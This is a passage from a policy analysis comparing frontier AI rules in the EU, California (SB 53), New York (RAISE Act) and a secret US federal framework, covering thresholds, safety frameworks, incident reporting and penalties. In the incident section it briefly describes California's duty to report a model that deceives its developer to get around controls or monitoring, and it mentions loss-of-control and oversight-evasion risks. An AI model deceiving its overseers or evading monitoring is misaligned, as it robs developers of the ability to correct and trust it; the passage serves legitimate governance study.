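This objection is strongest for the high-risk rules, on which Almada and Radu concentrated. The probability and severity of a biological attack are hard to estimate, but they are closer to what product safety law was designed for. Almada and Radu also argue that the Act's abstract requirements leave companies to decide what the law means in practice, a criticism that applies more directly to frontier models. Under the Code, developers choose their own danger levels, so a country that copied this approach would have to judge whether those levels were reasonable, probably with fewer experts than the AI Office has.

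South Korea's experience suggests that changing rules after copying them can also cause harm. According to Park, the law was originally meant to protect people affected by AI, such as a patient whose hospital uses it for diagnosis. The ministry shifted that protection towards "users", which can mean the hospital, in its rules for high-impact AI. AI suppliers now have to protect sophisticated customers who often control how the AI works. A presidential council has called for amendments to correct this.

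### Do borrowed concepts matter without the duties?

Some of the EU's influence could come from its categories. A government that shares them can exchange information with the AI Office even if it has no power over developers. For example, Kenya could keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the kinds of harm in the Code of Practice. If several reports pointed to the same fault in an American model, Kenya could pass them to the AI Office, which has the power to act. Schwab and colleagues describe an arrangement like this, which Iradukunda proposed, and repeat Iradukunda's warning that the partner with more resources would tend to set the agenda.

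Shared concepts would also make later laws easier to align. If two countries' laws both use a computing threshold, the countries can agree on a number. Aligning them is much harder if one law covers "advanced" models and the other covers anything that generates text.

Even the EU's concepts have not spread very widely yet. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or its subtypes across 17 jurisdictions. Only eight definitions used the term "general-purpose AI", while 27 used "generative AI", which describes what a model produces and indicates little about how capable it is. Only the EU and South Korea used a computing threshold.

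Governments also interpret the same danger differently. On loss of control, the United Arab Emirates' ethics guidelines say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and whether operators can shut a system down. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code requires developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A developer could satisfy one of these and fail another, and an incident that counts as loss of control in New South Wales might not count under the EU's Code.

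## Did the EU shape the frontier AI laws of California and New York?

California and New York have both passed laws for developers of frontier models. These laws are a better test of the EU's influence than those of Korea or Brazil, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. A developer cannot easily avoid its home state's law by giving up a market, as it can with a foreign law. If the state laws were based on EU rules, EU ideas would bind the leading developers even if they stopped selling to Europeans.

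The EU seems to have been one of several influences on California's law, and New York mostly copied California. Like the EU's rules, both laws require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers only have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses.

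A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets danger levels, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased model weights. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

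SB 53 does not prescribe tests or limit acceptable risk, but it does require companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. That could be a serious weakness, because many frameworks promise only what a company "may" do.

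SB 53 covers models used only inside the company more clearly than the AI Act does. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the final vote, lists the concessions, which included dropping independent audits due to start in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

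### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on changes, which they adopted in 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The changes brought New York's law much closer to California's. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. The final version instead uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the two laws as nearly identical in wording, though New York's is stricter in places.

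| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to companies with over $500 million in revenue | Follows California |
| Safety framework | Must set measurable danger levels and criteria for acceptable risk | Must describe the company's own approach, which the company then has to follow | Must describe the company's approach in detail, and the company has to carry it out |
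| Who sees it | The AI Office sees everything, and the public sees a summary if necessary | The public, with some redactions | The public |
| Evaluation | Explicit duty, including adversarial testing | No prescribed tests, but the company publishes a summary of its assessments | The company describes how it will evaluate its models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
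| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU can fine a large developer far more than California can. California would have to prove 1,800 violations, and obtain the maximum penalty for each, to match the largest EU fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $60 billion.

### What counts as an incident

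The EU and California both require developers to report serious incidents, but they define the term differently. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, the EU's Code of Practice gives the developer five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, the developer would not have to report it unless it led to death or bodily injury.

Suppose hackers use a model to wreck a power station, causing $200 million of damage but no injuries. Under the Code, the developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law would probably not require a report, because it covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

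California is stricter in one unusual case. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer has to report it even if no harm follows. The duty does not apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this the only trigger in either law that clearly works before harm occurs. They read the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as requiring actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The Code's deadline for reporting stolen weights is therefore slightly at odds with the Act, and a developer might dispute whether it must report a theft that has caused no harm. Gomez and colleagues also include property damage among the consequences that make a theft of weights reportable in California,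 but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower provisions, and the reporting duty is narrower.

To see what reporting rules miss, Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure with eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and applied it to ten incidents. One involved xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might seem a minor incident, but together they were severe. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a working rule for combining such cases, whereas EU financial regulation requires banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

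Schwab and colleagues conclude that California's two central concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. If California's drafters had worked mainly from the EU's text, they would probably have borrowed at least some of its categories of harm.

### Did California borrow from Brussels?

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 is direct evidence of some EU influence. It says the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was an earlier California bill, and the Working Group was a panel of experts that Newsom appointed after vetoing that bill. The analysis does not specify which provisions came from which source.

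The clearest sign of EU influence concerns which models the law should cover. The Working Group's report of June 2025 cited the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. It also noted that EU regulators can consider other measures, such as a model's capabilities or number of business users, and urged legislators to make thresholds easy to update. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, much as the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California apparently considered this approach but adopted a weaker one, since the final version only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature each year.

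The threshold is American. An executive order by President Joe Biden in October 2023 covered models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same phrase. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, also used 10^26 but went much further than SB 53. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, about two months before the first draft of the EU Code appeared.

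Wiener could still have drawn on the AI Act, whose negotiators had settled its main duties for general-purpose models by then. But the final Code came too late to be the source of SB 53's main provisions, which Wiener announced on 9 July 2025, one day before the EU published the Code. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the provisions drew on the Working Group's recommendations. That statement is only weak evidence against EU influence. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the last bill, so the sponsors had good reason to cite the governor's own experts and little to gain from mentioning the EU.

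### A common source in company policy

The similarities between the laws are easier to explain if both governments borrowed from the developers. Companies had published safety frameworks before either government required them. SB 53's opening findings describe such frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, but state that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the companies' frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York.

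This also fits what the laws have in common. Danger levels, matching safeguards and protection for model weights were already familiar from company policies. Even California's term "frontier AI framework" was already the title of Meta's policy. SB 53 lacks the Code's more distinctive requirements, including assessing harmful manipulation and promising not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Neither state's law has anything like the EU's duty to adopt a copyright policy.

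Some experts also advised both governments. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency rules. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and led the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Assembly committee cites repeatedly on the dangers of frontier models.

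Shared advisers make it hard to tell whether California borrowed from the EU. An expert who worked in Brussels might bring an EU idea to Sacramento, or offer both governments an idea that predates their laws. The overlap in advisers does show that California could have reached similar conclusions without studying the EU's text.

Company policy probably explains most of what the laws share. The AI Act gave California a precedent to consult, which is a weak de jure effect at best. Copying between the two states is much clearer, since New York replaced its own definition of an incident with California's.

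Bradford's account, in which companies that already comply with EU rules lobby for the same rules at home, does not fit very well either. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its framework was older than the EU duties. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

OpenAI came closer to what Bradford describes when it asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature did not accept the idea. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal rules, but not foreign ones, as a substitute for the state's incident reporting.

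### Which rule sets the baseline?

A developer that sells worldwide has to satisfy the EU and California, and soon New York too. If it uses one process for all of them, that process has to meet the strictest rule on each point, as in Bradford's mixed case.

If a developer loses control of a frontier model and someone dies, the Code gives the developer 10 days to report it. California gives 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger, and New York will give 72 hours from January 2027. A company with a single incident team will therefore prepare to report within three days, or within one day in an emergency, so the EU's deadline for deaths will hardly matter. For the wrecked power station, the EU's two-day deadline would come first.

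The EU sets the baseline for testing, because it explicitly requires testing and the Code describes in detail how to do it. California sets the baseline for public disclosure, because the Code lets companies keep most of a framework confidential, while a framework published to comply with California law is available to everyone. California's rules on internal use are also more useful for now, since it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

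For less powerful models, the EU often has the only binding rules. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the Act's stricter tier but below the American thresholds. According to the estimates Schwab and colleagues use, no model from France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere has reached California's threshold.

Sometimes the duties differ too much for one document to satisfy them all. California wants a framework that the public can read, whereas the AI Office wants details that a company would not publish. Anthropic published its separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that California's law prompted it, even though the EU duties had already applied for four months. California could impose penalties from January 2026, while the European Commission had to wait until August.

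SB 53 also gives companies a legal reason to keep their voluntary policies separate from their California frameworks. If a company put a promise it made to the AI Office into its California framework, the state's attorney general could penalise it for breaking that promise. The EU commitment would then have legal force in the United States, even though no American legislature had adopted it. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible in the California framework and put its other commitments elsewhere.

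### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government may be creating a rival standard, but it has kept the terms secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration said it had finished a voluntary framework for these reviews by 1 August. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

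On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy formally requested the text of the White House framework for testing AI models, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the framework. By then a coalition from the left and right was also calling for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that few open-source developers had been able to preview it.

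Outsiders can't compare the framework with the EU's rules duty by duty without its text. It could still have considerable influence because American reviewers would see a model before release, when the company could change it for every market, whereas the AI Office may not receive a company's report until the day of release. If the American reviewers asked for a safeguard and the developer built it into the model, Europeans would get it too.

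The federal government has already influenced model releases without publishing a rule. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) describes how OpenAI agreed, through informal negotiation, to release forthcoming models only to partners the government had vetted.

More is public about a separate agreement from the end of September, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU Code. The audits could also go further than SB 53, since legislators had removed audits from that bill. But the agreement is voluntary, and a company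 that breaks it faces no fine like the EU's.

In California, a federal standard would have an advantage over the EU's. The state could accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting rules, provided the federal requirements were at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then failed to meet it would violate California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding. When the state reviews its definition of a frontier model, it must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

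Congress could go further and override the state laws altogether. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding these two would generally take an act of Congress. If Congress did so without imposing comparable duties, the AI Act would matter more to American developers because it would be the main law still requiring them to assess and report on their most capable models.
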